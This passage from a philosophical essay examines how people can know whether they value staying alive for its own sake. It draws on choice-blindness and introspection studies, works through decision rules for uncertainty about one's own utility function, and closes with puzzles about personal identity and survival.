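People may not care much which of two strangers is more attractive, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried a similar trick with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements, then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that they should. About 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally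 against their original view at least once. Even when people had chosen the most extreme rating, they missed nearly a third of the reversals.

If a questionnaire wrongly recorded that Anna wanted to live for its own sake, she might defend that answer too. But the more strongly people agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more often they noticed that their answer had been changed. Politically active people also noticed reversed answers about current issues more often than reversed answers about abstract principles. Many people have thought about death for longer than they have thought about current issues or abstract principles, though perhaps not about whether they want to avoid it for its own sake.

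Some participants may also notice a swap and keep quiet. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Sackur and Reyes, 2025) found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Politeness or trust can't be the whole explanation, because Vogel found that people still missed false feedback even when told to look for it. People also don't always lose their original opinions. Other experimenters altered the scores participants had given to faces, told them about the trick and asked for the original scores. Participants gave the altered score only 3% of the time.

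Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment but added a guided interview for one of the three swapped photographs. They gave the participant the photograph face down and interviewed her before she turned it over. The interviewer asked her to return to the moment of choosing and recall what she had seen, heard and felt, and steered her away from general justifications. Participants detected 80% of the swaps after an interview, but without one they detected about as few as in the original experiment.

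Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can learn to observe how they make decisions. Their result is impressive, but it is more direct evidence that participants remembered which face they had chosen. Anyone who spends several minutes recalling a face will more easily notice when she is shown a different one, even if she is wrong about why she liked the face she chose.

A guided interview might still help Owen recall what went through his mind when the dread began, such as a picture of himself lying alone in the dark. But he would still have to infer his terminal values from what he recalled, because they are not events he could remember.

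### Preferences that form during questioning

A person may also have no definite preference until someone asks for it. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The safer bet is worth 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 on average, and the riskier one 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough. People choosing between the bets pay more attention to the chance of winning. People's answers therefore depend on whether they are asked to choose a bet or price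 it, and many psychologists infer that people often construct a preference while answering.

*Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (Schilbach, 2020) discusses a related finding called coherent arbitrariness. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people how much money they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise. An arbitrary sum they had just considered affected their first answer, but they then sensibly asked for more money for longer noises.

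The same could happen if a researcher asked Beth how many good years she would give up to delay her death by a century. A number in the question might influence her first answer, and she might then keep her later answers consistent with it. Her consistency would not show that she had a definite k before anyone asked. These experiments give less reason to doubt that her k is above 0. A traveller can be sure that she wants to go on a holiday without knowing whether it is worth $900 or $1,200 to her.

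### How self-knowledge might work

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks people are often wrong even about what they are feeling. In "The Unreliability of Naive Introspection" (2008), he describes his wife saying he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He examines himself honestly, finds no anger and denies it. He thinks she is usually right, because reading his face is a better guide to his feelings than his own introspection.

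Owen is unlikely to have been wrong about a dread that kept him awake. Schwitzgebel's doubts apply more strongly to someone who says she feels calm about death, because a mild anxiety could affect her plans without her noticing it.

In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) accepts that people can introspect sensations and mental images, but argues that they learn about their beliefs and desires by interpreting themselves, with the same abilities they use to interpret other people. According to the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), on this view people differ from outside observers only in having extra evidence about themselves, such as inner speech and visual imagery.

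According to Peters, Carruthers draws on Michael Gazzaniga's experiments with split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In one well-known case, Gazzaniga showed the instruction "walk" only to the half that couldn't speak. The patient stood up and, when Gazzaniga asked why, said he was going to get a drink. He thought he was reporting an intention, but he had made it up. Carruthers infers that our impression of having direct access to our own minds is not good evidence that we have it. That seems right, but a case of brain damage can't show that the impression is always false.

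If Carruthers is correct, Owen still has to interpret his thought "I don't want it all to end". It could express either a wish to avoid annihilation or a wish to keep seeing his friends. Carruthers can also accept that the people Morris and colleagues studied knew more than their observers, who couldn't hear thoughts they may have had while choosing, such as "that kitchen is tiny".

Other philosophers think people discover what they want by considering the thing itself. Alex Byrne argues that a person can find out whether she wants something by asking whether it is desirable. To find out whether she wants to go to the beach, she thinks about the sun and the water, not about her mind. Moran would say she is making up her mind about what she wants rather than discovering it.

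Byrne's method works less well for terminal values, because people can value things they don't judge valuable, as the miser does. A woman who wants to live for its own sake might accept Raz's argument that life has no value of its own. If she then used Byrne's method, she might conclude that she doesn't want to live for its own sake, even though she still does.

Byrne could reply that she should consider how appealing survival seems, whatever her theory of value. But when she imagines next year, she may be drawn to her garden or her grandchildren. She would have to imagine the year without them to find out whether survival itself appeals to her.

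### Imagining life without its contents

Philosophers often recommend testing whether a value is terminal by imagining a case where it serves no other value. They might ask, "Would you still want to live if you had nobody to see, nothing to finish and nothing to enjoy?" *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* says that these questions can often show people where their values come from, but warns that the imagined cases can mislead.

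People can be bad at judging what affects them. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected students, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the effect. Students who hadn't read it predicted it would have increased the effect on them too.

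The researchers also asked 75 students how much electric shock they would take in an experiment. Some of the instructions included an assurance that the shocks would do "no permanent damage". The assurance made no difference to the answers, but most students who saw it said it had, and those who didn't see it tended to say it would have. If people can misjudge how one sentence affected an answer they have just given, they could easily misjudge how much of their wish to live would remain if they lost everything else.

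A person may also fail to imagine the case she is asked about. Suppose she is asked about a year that contains nothing good or bad, so that c is 0 and she should want to live through it only if her k is above 0. Her answer depends on the year she actually imagines, which may contain something good or bad.

| What she imagines | c in the imagined year | k | Value of the year | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
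| Nothing good or bad | 0 | 5 | 5 | Live |
| A 10% chance of a good year worth 50 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Live |
| Mild loneliness | −8 | 5 | −3 | Die |

A woman with no terminal wish to live may choose the year because she can't quite believe that it will be empty, while one who has that wish may refuse it because a life without company or plans seems lonely to her, although the question didn't mention loneliness. Asking either woman what she pictured would help, since even Carruthers thinks that people can introspect their mental images, but it would not reveal hopes or worries that she didn't picture.

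Fear makes the test even harder, because people may feel it regardless of what they are asked to assume. Some people tremble on the glass walkway above the Grand Canyon although they are sure it will hold. The philosopher Tamar Gendler (2008) calls the state behind this reaction an "alief", an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes. Someone who imagines a painless death that deprives her of nothing may feel dread in the same way, so she can learn little about her terminal values from the dread.

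For example, suppose that 90 out of 100 women with a terminal wish to live would feel dread during the test, and so would 80 out of 100 women without a terminal one. If the two groups are equally large, 90 of the 170 women who feel dread have the terminal wish. Feeling dread therefore raises the probability that a woman has the terminal wish only from 50% to about 53%.

People also tend to imagine themselves as still present when they try to imagine their own deaths. Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, described a man who pities himself at the thought of his corpse because he imagines himself standing beside it. In 1915 Sigmund Freud wrote that whenever we try to imagine our own death, we are still present as spectators. A woman who pictures her family crying at her funeral may hate being unable to comfort them. She would then be reacting to the experience of being helpless and ignored,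 which she could not have if death annihilated her.

The habit persists even in people who reject an afterlife. In 2002 the psychologist Jesse Bering asked people about the mind of a man who had just died in a car crash. Some participants believed the mind ends completely at death, but about a third of their answers about the dead man's emotions and desires implied that he still had them.

Nagel doubted that this mistake explains why people object to death. He pointed out that we can't imagine being unconscious from the inside either, yet people who dread death don't usually mind being unconscious. This is a good reply to the view that the fear of death is simply a failure of imagination, but it doesn't make the test reliable. A person who falls asleep expects to wake up, so her lack of worry about sleep fits both a terminal wish to live and a wish for what tomorrow will bring.

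She can think about annihilation without picturing it, just as she can prefer one pension to another without imagining every payment. She can consider only the fact that her conscious life will end on one date or another. This avoids the imaginary funeral, but she may find that she has no strong reaction to a date.

### What a careful report can support

Self-reports are more useful when they describe a change. Owen might say that he used to picture himself alone in the dark, and that his dread stopped when he gave up the picture. He may be right about the image and the feeling even if he can't observe how his motives depend on one another. His report is evidence that he dreaded loneliness, and it would be stronger evidence if the dread came back with the picture.

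But Owen may misremember how he used to feel. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell changed people's opinions by having them write essays against their own views. When asked what their opinions had been a week earlier, the participants gave their new ones. After reading Epicurus, Owen might likewise say that he never minded annihilation. A note he wrote before opening the book would be better evidence than his memory.

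To find out whether her k is above 0, a person could use Morris and colleagues' method. She could make many choices between imaginary futures in which the contents of her remaining years and the date of her death vary separately, then report how much weight she gave each. She could repeat the choices on another day with different figures, in case the first ones influenced her. A friend who had seen all her choices could also try to estimate these weights. If her report fitted the choices better than her friend's estimate did, she would have some reason to think that she wasn't just relying on common sense about why people want to live.

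Even then, the date might matter to her because a later one left more time for a cure or made her feel calmer now. She could consider each of these explanations and look for others, preferably with help from someone who expected to find one. If none seemed right, she could report that she cares about not dying and can't find anything else that she wants it for. Her report would be some evidence of a terminal value, and its strength would depend on how well she notices her other motives.

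## How should someone represent uncertainty about their own terminal values?

Someone can examine her motives carefully and still not know whether she wants to live for its own sake. Suppose she has to act before she finds out, but there is a fact about it, just as there is a fact about whether a lost climber is alive.

Nora, for example, has to choose between two futures like Limbo Man's. In one she lives ten good years, with extra good things worth another 0.6 of a good year. In the other she lives the same ten good years without the extras, but a 100-year coma partway through delays her annihilation by a century. She knows how much she values good years, but not whether k, the weight she gives to each year of delay, is 0 or 0.01. She thinks the two are equally likely.

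### Averaging over utility functions

The standard proposal is that Nora should treat this doubt like a doubt about the weather. She gives a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, to each utility function she might have. She then works out the expected utility of each option according to each function, and averages the results using her credences as weights:

value of an option = Σ (credence in U) × (expected utility of the option according to U)

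Each future scores its good years plus k times the years until annihilation, as it did for Limbo Man.

| Hypothesis | Credence | Ordinary life | Coma | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0.5 | 10.6 | 10 | Ordinary life, by 0.6 |
| k = 0.01 | 0.5 | 10.7 | 11.1 | Coma, by 0.4 |
| Average | | 10.65 | 10.55 | Ordinary life, by 0.1 |

According to this proposal, Nora should choose the ordinary life.

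In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) used such an average for a computer system that makes decisions for a user without fully knowing what the user wants. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* (2020) argues that people should reason about themselves the same way, because doubts about preferences should play the same role in a decision as doubts about facts.

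Someone might be unsure of her own preferences, for example because they can change too slowly to notice. If Nora's k had drifted down from 0.01 to 0 over many years, there would have been times when she couldn't reasonably be sure which future she preferred. Defining preferences by choices wouldn't remove the doubt, since people can also be unsure what they would choose.

Averaging makes Nora choose between futures exactly as she would if she were certain that her k was 0.005, because the average of G and G + 0.01T is G + 0.005T. A weak wish to live and an even chance of a stronger one therefore lead to different choices only when she can learn more about her values, since someone who was certain of her k wouldn't give up anything to find out what it was.

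Philosophers have worked out this approach in most detail for uncertainty about morality. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know these facts but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Where the moral theories she takes seriously allow the calculation, the book recommends the option with the highest expected "choiceworthiness", meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. This is the formula above, with moral theories in place of utility functions.

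Averaging takes account of how much is at stake. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, compares this with wearing a seat belt, which people do even though they think a crash is unlikely. But averaging also lets a very unlikely hypothesis determine the choice. Suppose Nora is 99% sure that her k is 0, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 1, so that merely existing for a year is worth as much to her as everything in a good year. If k is 1, the coma is better by 100 − 0.6 = 99.4, and if k is 0, it is worse by 0.6. The coma is then better on average by 0.01 × 99.4 − 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.4, so she would choose it because of a wish she is almost sure she doesn't have.

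Philosophers call this swamping. It may be the right result if her credence really is 1%. But she would choose the ordinary life if her credence were 0.1%, and hardly anyone can tell such small credences apart.

### Learning about oneself

When Nora learns something relevant about herself, she can revise her credences with Bayes' rule:

new credence in U = (old credence in U) × P(evidence | U) / P(evidence)

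The coma becomes the better choice for her once her credence that k is 0.01 rises above 0.6. With the figures in the earlier example, dread at the thought of a painless death that deprived her of nothing would raise her credence only from 0.5 to about 0.53, so it shouldn't change her choice. She would need four independent signs of the same strength, which would raise her credence to about 0.62. Four nights of dread wouldn't be enough, because the dread probably had the same cause each night.

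Boutilier makes a related criticism of methods that evaluate each question separately by how much its answer would improve the decision. Such methods stop asking questions when no single answer could change the decision, even if several answers together would. His own system plans a sequence of questions and weighs what it might learn against the effort of answering them.

The system also allows for wrong answers. Suppose that, when asked about an imaginary coma, Nora would choose it 80% of the time if her k were 0.01 and 30% of the time if it were 0, perhaps because she couldn't help hoping for a cure. If she chooses the coma, her credence in a k of 0.01 rises to 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73, and she should take the real coma too. If she refuses, her credence falls to about 0.22.

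Bayes' rule can't help Nora if she is wrong about what her evidence means. In one version of de Font-Reaulx's theory, a learner has credences over hypotheses about basic value and revises them after every reward signal. These credences settle on the truth only if one of the hypotheses describes the learner correctly and the signals aren't systematically misleading. If Nora's dread comes from picturing herself alone in the dark, but she counts each attack of dread as evidence that she wants to avoid annihilation, each one will make her more confident of the wrong answer.

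### Why the choice of scale matters

Nora's average also depends on the scale of the utility numbers, which her preferences don't determine. A utility function represents how she ranks her options, including gambles, and the relative sizes of the differences between them. If we double all its numbers, or add 100 to each, it still represents the same preferences.

Suppose we double the utilities on the hypothesis that Nora's k is 0.01, so that the ordinary life scores 21.4 and the coma 22.2. She would make the same choices with these utilities as with the old ones, but the average now favours the coma. If we instead rescale both functions so that the worse option scores 0 and the better one scores 1, the two options tie on average.

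| Scale | Average for the ordinary life | Average for the coma | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.65 | 10.55 | Ordinary life, by 0.1 |
| Second function doubled | 16.0 | 16.1 | Coma, by 0.1 |
| Both functions from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |

Boutilier (2003) calls the average of expected utilities "expected expected utility" and warns that decisions based on it are sensitive to how one represents each utility function. He had noted in the earlier paper that averaging needs "calibration assumptions", and suggested that readers worried about this could think of the utilities as amounts of money.

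Makins calls this the Scale Problem, and it affects moral theories as well. In one of his examples, a lottery winner has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that assigns a value of 1,000 to donating her winnings to an effective charity and 10 to helping her family, and a credence of 0.6 in a theory that assigns 40 to the charity and 60 to her family. Donating has the higher expected value, 424 to 40. But if we divide the first theory's numbers by 100, which doesn't change what that theory implies she should do, helping her family has the higher expected value, about 36 to 28.

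A convention for choosing the scale does no harm when there is only one utility function to represent. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses two such conventions, in which the weights a person gives to different features of an outcome either add up to 1 or form a vector of length 1. Both sets of weights describe the same preferences, so researchers can convert one into the other when convenient.

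Making the weights add up to 1 causes trouble when we average across hypotheses, because the result depends on the units. On the second hypothesis, Nora's weights on a good year and a year of delay are 1 and 0.01, so making them add up to 1 hardly changes them. But if she measures the delay in centuries, the weights are 1 and 1. Making them add up to 1 then halves both and cuts the coma's advantage on that hypothesis from 0.4 to 0.2. How much she cares about delay compared with everything else can't depend on the unit she uses.

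*Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) states that the usual way to compare different people's utilities is to give the worst outcome 0 and the best outcome 1, but that the worst outcome may not be equally bad for everyone. For example, someone who terminally values not dying has more to lose by dying than someone who wants only what life contains. Scoring immediate death as 0 and the best life as 1 for both of them hides this difference.

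The ranges also depend on which options are available. Suppose Nora could also choose to die today, which scores 0 under either hypothesis. If we rescale both functions to run from 0 to 1 again, the ordinary life now averages about 0.98 and the coma about 0.97, so adding an option she would never take has broken the tie between them.

### What could fix the scale?

Nora does have a natural common unit, because both hypotheses give a good year a value of 1. If she is wondering whether she has a wish to delay annihilation on top of her other desires, she has no reason to think those desires would be stronger or weaker if she did. In that case the original scale seems right, and she should choose the ordinary life.

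This method doesn't always work. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being, with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for the worse off. Both theories imply that saving two people in the same position is twice as good as saving one, so we might try to set the value of saving one equal on both.

Suppose a drug would give someone nine more years, and the prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the utilitarian counts a gain of 25 − 16 = 9, and the prioritarian counts √25 − √16 = 1. Treating these gains as equal makes one prioritarian unit worth nine utilitarian units. For a 64-year-old, the utilitarian gain is still 9, but the prioritarian gain is only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit is worth about 17 utilitarian units. Nora avoids this difficulty because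 both her hypotheses value every good year equally, however many she has already had. If one of them gave less weight to later years, she would have to specify which good year was the unit.

She may also be wrong to assume that her desire for good years is equally strong under both hypotheses. MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in the view that the welfare of all animals matters equally. Someone who had given human welfare 10,000 times as much weight as animal welfare could adopt this view by valuing animal welfare more or by valuing human welfare less. They regard these as two theories, each of which a person may give some credence.

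By analogy, Nora could split her credence in a k of 0.01 between the original function and the doubled one, which describes a woman who cares twice as much about everything. If she gives each a credence of 0.25, the coma gains 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.3 and the ordinary life gains 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so they tie.

Whether caring about a set of things differs from caring twice as much about all of them depends on what terminal values are. If they are only patterns of choice, there is no difference, and nothing fixes the common scale. If they are states of the brain, one person's desires could all be stronger than another's. De Font-Reaulx, for example, defines basic value as a quantity that affects motivation in proportion to its size. On his view, scientists might be able to discover the common scale.

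*Uncertain preferences in rational decision* suggests that the problem may be easier for one person than for a set of moral theories. When Nora wonders whether she wants the delay a lot or only slightly, she considers both possibilities from a single standpoint, so she may already be using a common scale. The paper also mentions the philosopher Jacob Ross's idea that attitudes like disappointment come in degrees and that the right degree depends on how much is at stake. Nora could compare how disappointed she should be to lose the century of delay, if she does want it, with how disappointed she should be to lose the extra good things. This comparison seems sensible, although people often predict their feelings badly.

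For moral theories, Makins proposes instead that the lottery winner ask how much she would desire each option, supposing that a given theory was true. Her desires then supply the common scale. A theory that assigns large numbers doesn't automatically swamp the others, because her desires needn't be proportional to those numbers.

This is promising for morality because a person's desires are separate from the theory she is unsure about. But Nora is unsure about her desires. She can suppose that her k is 0.01 and ask how much she would then want the coma, but that only gives her the second utility function again. To use Makins's solution, she would need a further desire she was sure of, such as a desire to satisfy whichever wishes she turns out to have. She would also have to know how strongly she wanted to satisfy each.

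### Doing without a common scale

Nora could avoid comparing the two functions by acting on whichever hypothesis she finds more likely. This fails when the less likely preference would be much stronger. In *Uncertain preferences in rational decision*, Katherine is deciding whether to have another child. If she probably slightly prefers to have one but may strongly prefer not to, acting on the more likely preference could be too risky.

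The rule's result also depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. If her credence is 0.4 that k is 0, 0.3 that it is 0.01 and 0.3 that it is 0.02, the likeliest single hypothesis is that she has no terminal wish to live. Yet her total credence that she has one is 0.6.

It can also miss a good compromise. Suppose doctors also offer Nora a 50-year coma with extra good things worth 0.4 of a good year. This option isn't the best on either hypothesis, but it comes close on both.

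| Option | If k = 0 | If k = 0.01 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life, with 0.6 extra | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.65 |
| 50-year coma, with 0.4 extra | 10.4 | 11.0 | 10.7 |
| 100-year coma, with no extra | 10 | 11.1 | 10.55 |

The shorter coma has the highest average, and it still does if we multiply the second function by any number between about 0.67 and 4, so Nora can choose it without knowing exactly how the two functions compare. People who are unsure of their values may often do best to look for options like this before worrying about how to scale the functions.

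Others would treat the hypotheses as voters. Under the Borda rule, each hypothesis gives an option one point for every option it ranks lower. Nora's three options then tie with two points each, although the shorter coma loses only a little on either hypothesis. MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule for theories that only rank options. They reject it for theories that also compare the sizes of the differences between options, because it ignores those sizes.

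Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option as equally good on every theory, and the worst option as equally bad. Amartya Sen had already objected to using the same method to combine people's preferences, because other methods treat everyone just as symmetrically. Andrew Sepielli called Lockhart's proposal arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues reply that an equalising method need not be arbitrary if it gives theories equal influence when there is no fact about how they compare. They argue that the best way to do this is to give every theory's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. For Nora's three options, this multiplies the second function by about 1.47 relative to the first. Lockhart's method would multiply it by 1.5, so the shorter coma is the best option under both methods.

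It isn't obvious why Nora should want her hypotheses to have equal influence. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. At most one of her two functions is really hers, and if that function represents only faint desires, she has no reason to treat them as strong. Giving the hypotheses equal influence makes more sense as a last resort, when there is no fact about how the two functions compare.

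It also makes more sense for someone who expects her values to change. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person deciding whether to adopt a child or emigrate should think of herself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. Unlike Nora's two hypotheses, more than one of these selves may be real, so it is easier to see why each should have some influence.

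Bargaining also avoids the need for a common scale. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have explored treating moral theories as parties to a negotiation. Under the mathematician John Nash's rule, equally powerful parties choose the option that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get if the talks failed. Doubling one party's utilities doubles every product, so it doesn't change which option is chosen.

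If failing to reach a deal would give each of Nora's hypotheses its worst outcome, the shorter coma has a product of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and the other two options have a product of 0. But if it would lead to the ordinary life, the shorter coma would be worse by 0.2 under the first hypothesis, so there would be no deal. Nora would have to decide what happens without a deal, which is about as hard as deciding how her hypotheses' scales compare.

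Some rules don't use credences but still need a common scale. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003) uses a rule that picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best choice. With only the original two options, Nora could lose 0.4 by choosing the ordinary life and 0.6 by choosing the coma, so the rule favours the ordinary life. If we double the second function, the possible loss from the ordinary life becomes 0.8 and the rule favours the coma.

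Perhaps Nora doesn't have to find a single correct answer. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, think the dominant views of such choices demand too much of people. In their view, a permissible option is one that maximises expected utility relative to preferences that it is permissible to have. If Nora is permitted to compare her hypotheses on either the original scale or the doubled one, she is permitted to choose either the ordinary life or the 100-year coma.

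### Keeping options open

People who are unsure what they will want often try to postpone the choice. Someone who doesn't know whether she will feel like salad or steak may prefer a restaurant that serves both over a restaurant that serves just one. If she already knew which she would choose, she would have no reason to want the longer menu.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who never mind having extra options and who may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. He showed that, under certain conditions, such a person chooses as if she were "uncertain about future tastes". She values a menu by working out the best dish on it for each taste she might have, then adding up the results:

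value of a menu = Σ (weight of a taste) × (utility of the best option on the menu, given that taste)

The formula also works for Nora, who is unsure of her present values, if she will learn her k before she has to choose. Having only the ordinary life available is worth 10.65 to her, and having only the 100-year coma is worth 10.55. If she can choose between them after learning her k, she will take the ordinary life if k is 0, for 10.6, and the coma if k is 0.01, for 11.1, which averages 10.85.

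Gorno and Natenzon prove in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that the choices of anyone who never minds extra options also fit a person who is extremely pessimistic about her future tastes. So Kreps's result doesn't show that people who like flexibility have credences about their tastes.

Even if Nora has credences, her choices may not reveal them. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that standard models of this kind can't separate tastes from beliefs. In Nora's case, doubling the second utility function has the same effect on her decisions as raising her credence in it from a half to two thirds. An observer who saw her choose the coma therefore couldn't tell whether she thought a wish for delay was likely or thought it would be strong.

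Economists have found ways to separate the probabilities of a person's tastes from their strengths. Sadowski lets her choices between menus depend on events that everyone can observe. Ahn and Sarver (2013) combine her choices between menus with her later choices from them, which vary from one occasion to the next. If she correctly anticipates those later choices, the combined data reveal both the probabilities and the strengths. This could work for dinner, where she wants steak on some evenings and salad on others. It is much less useful to Nora, who will choose only once and whose k may not vary at all.

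### What it is worth to find out

On the original scale, learning her k before choosing is worth 10.85 − 10.65 = 0.2 to Nora, so she should be willing to give up as much as a fifth of a good year, or about ten weeks, to find out. The value of learning an ordinary fact is calculated the same way. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jonny, who can rent a beach stall for $10 and will sell $50 worth of ice cream if it is sunny and none if it rains. If the chance of rain is 50%, renting the stall is worth $15 on average. With a perfect forecast, he would rent it only on a sunny day and average $20, so the forecast is worth $5.

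Less reliable evidence is worth less. The question about an imaginary coma would raise Nora's average from 10.65 to about 10.72, so it is worth roughly 0.07, or a little under four weeks. A single attack of dread is worth nothing to her because it wouldn't change her choice. According to a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967, evidence an agent gives up nothing to get never makes her expected result worse, since she can always ignore it.

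All this assumes that investigating Nora's values doesn't change them. If she reads Epicurus every night to discover her k, she may change it, and she will then have learned what she wants now but not what she wanted when she started.

The prospect of learning more about their own values gives an unsure person a reason to stay alive. Suppose a woman doesn't know whether her k is 0, like Anna's, or 10, like Beth's, in the earlier units where a good year is worth 50. She has a credence of 0.4 that it is 10. She expects ten slightly bad years, each worth −5 apart from survival. Each year's expected value to her is −5 + 0.4 × 10 = −1, so if she could never learn more about herself, she would rather die now than live through them.

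Now suppose that she will know her k by the end of the first year. If it is 10, she will live the other nine years, each worth 5, for a total of 45. If it is 0, she will choose to die and lose nothing further. Staying alive for the first year is then worth −1 + 0.4 × 45 = 17. Even if her credence in a k of 10 were only 0.1, it would be worth −4 + 0.1 × 45 = 0.5. The difference arises because death is irreversible, whereas if she stays alive she can still choose to die after learning that she doesn't value survival.

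Her reason for living through the first year is instrumental, and she has it even if her k is really 0. This undermines one of the better tests for a terminal wish to live, because someone with Anna's values who is unsure of them may choose to live through a slightly bad year, as Beth would. The patient who would sacrifice a lot to keep an empty year might also want time to find out whether she values it. Her choice would be better evidence of a terminal wish if she no longer expected to learn anything about herself.

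## What if there is no fact about what someone values?

Nora was unsure how much weight she gives to each year of delay, and she assumed there was an answer she didn't know. But her behaviour may fit several values of k equally well, and different ways of reflecting may lead her to different ones. If nothing else about her settles the matter, there is no answer for her to find, and she needs another way to describe her values and to choose.

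### Where the facts could run out

There might be no fact about whether a person has a terminal value at all, as with the original Owen if some paths of reflection preserve his wish and others don't. Or, as with the milder Owen, a person might definitely have a terminal value without there being a fact about how much it weighs.

The facts might also leave open exactly what someone values. Suppose a woman definitely wants to avoid death for its own sake, and would definitely give up a hundredth of a good year for each year of delay. The facts might still not settle which futures count as delaying her death. This rarely matters in ordinary life, because her heartbeat, thoughts and memories usually all end at about the same time, but philosophers have imagined cases in which they don't.

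### What counts as not dying?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined surgeons who replace a man's cells with copies of Greta Garbo's. The man survives if they replace 1% of his cells, but if they replace all of them, a copy of Garbo has taken his place. Between these two cases is a long series of operations, each replacing slightly more cells than the one before, and it is hard to believe that a few extra cells could make the difference between life and death. Parfit concluded that for operations in the middle of the series, the question "Will he survive?" may have no answer, even for someone who knows exactly what the surgeons will do.

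He also imagined surgeons dividing a man's brain and putting one half into the body of each of his two identical brothers. Both people who wake up remember the man's life and believe they are him. They can't both be him, because they are two people, and nothing favours one over the other. Yet if neither is him, he has died because both transplants succeeded, when he would have survived if only one had. Parfit thought the man should regard division as about as good as ordinary survival, even if nobody afterwards is him.

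The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such cases with an amoeba that splits in two. Arguably the original amoeba no longer exists, although the processes that kept it alive never stopped. Some philosophers say it ceased to exist without dying, while others say it died in an unusual way. The definition of annihilation doesn't settle the case of the divided man either. Consciousness continues in two bodies, but whether his has ended depends on whether he is one of the survivors.

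A wish not to die may be too vague to determine which outcomes it rules out. A woman might want a certain human animal to stay conscious, some future experiences to be hers, or somebody to carry on her memories and plans. In ordinary life all three wishes lead to the same choices, so her past choices may not show which she has. Byrne describes a commuter who has been teleporting to Mars for years when she begins to wonder whether stepping into the machine is a covert form of suicide. She might learn exactly how the machine works and still not know whether it gives her what she wants.

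A correct theory of personal identity might not help her. If animalists are right that she is a human animal, she may still care more about her memories than about the animal. But if she simply wants *herself* to survive, then whenever it is indeterminate whether she survives, it is also indeterminate whether she gets what she wants.

J. Robert G. Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, asks how such a person should choose. (He is not Bernard Williams, who wrote about categorical desires.) He uses the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's example of a machine called the Cabinet. Alpha enters it, a person called Omega comes out, and it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that they are the same person. Alpha cares only about himself. Before he goes in, a broker offers to make Omega rich if Alpha pays $100, which he would otherwise spend on a party.

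| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

The table gives a life that ends at the Cabinet a value of −100, and adds 100 for the later years, 100 for the riches and 10 for the party. If the Cabinet gave Alpha a 50% chance of survival, investing would be worth 0 on average and refusing −40, so he should invest. But Alpha already knows everything that will happen in the Cabinet, so he has no such chance to calculate with.

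Parfit suggests asking how strongly memories, plans and other psychological links connect Alpha and Omega, instead of whether Omega is Alpha. If the connection has a strength of 0.7, Alpha should count Omega's life at 70% of its value. Investing is then worth −100 + 0.7 × 200 = 40, and refusing is worth −90 + 0.7 × 100 = −20.

David Lewis wanted to keep the ordinary view that survival is what matters. He held that a person is a series of momentary stages that are all connected to one another above some threshold, and that nothing picks out one exact threshold. If Alpha and Omega are connected to degree 0.7, they are the same person on 70% of the thresholds. Survival then comes in degrees that match Parfit's. But as Williams points out, this doesn't tell us how much someone who cares about survival should care about surviving on 70% of the thresholds.

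### A set of utility functions

Lewis's treatment of thresholds follows a common approach to vagueness. We can draw the line between red and orange in many acceptable places, and none is uniquely correct. A patch is determinately red if it is red wherever we acceptably draw the line. If it is red for some acceptable lines and not others, then it is indeterminate whether it is red.

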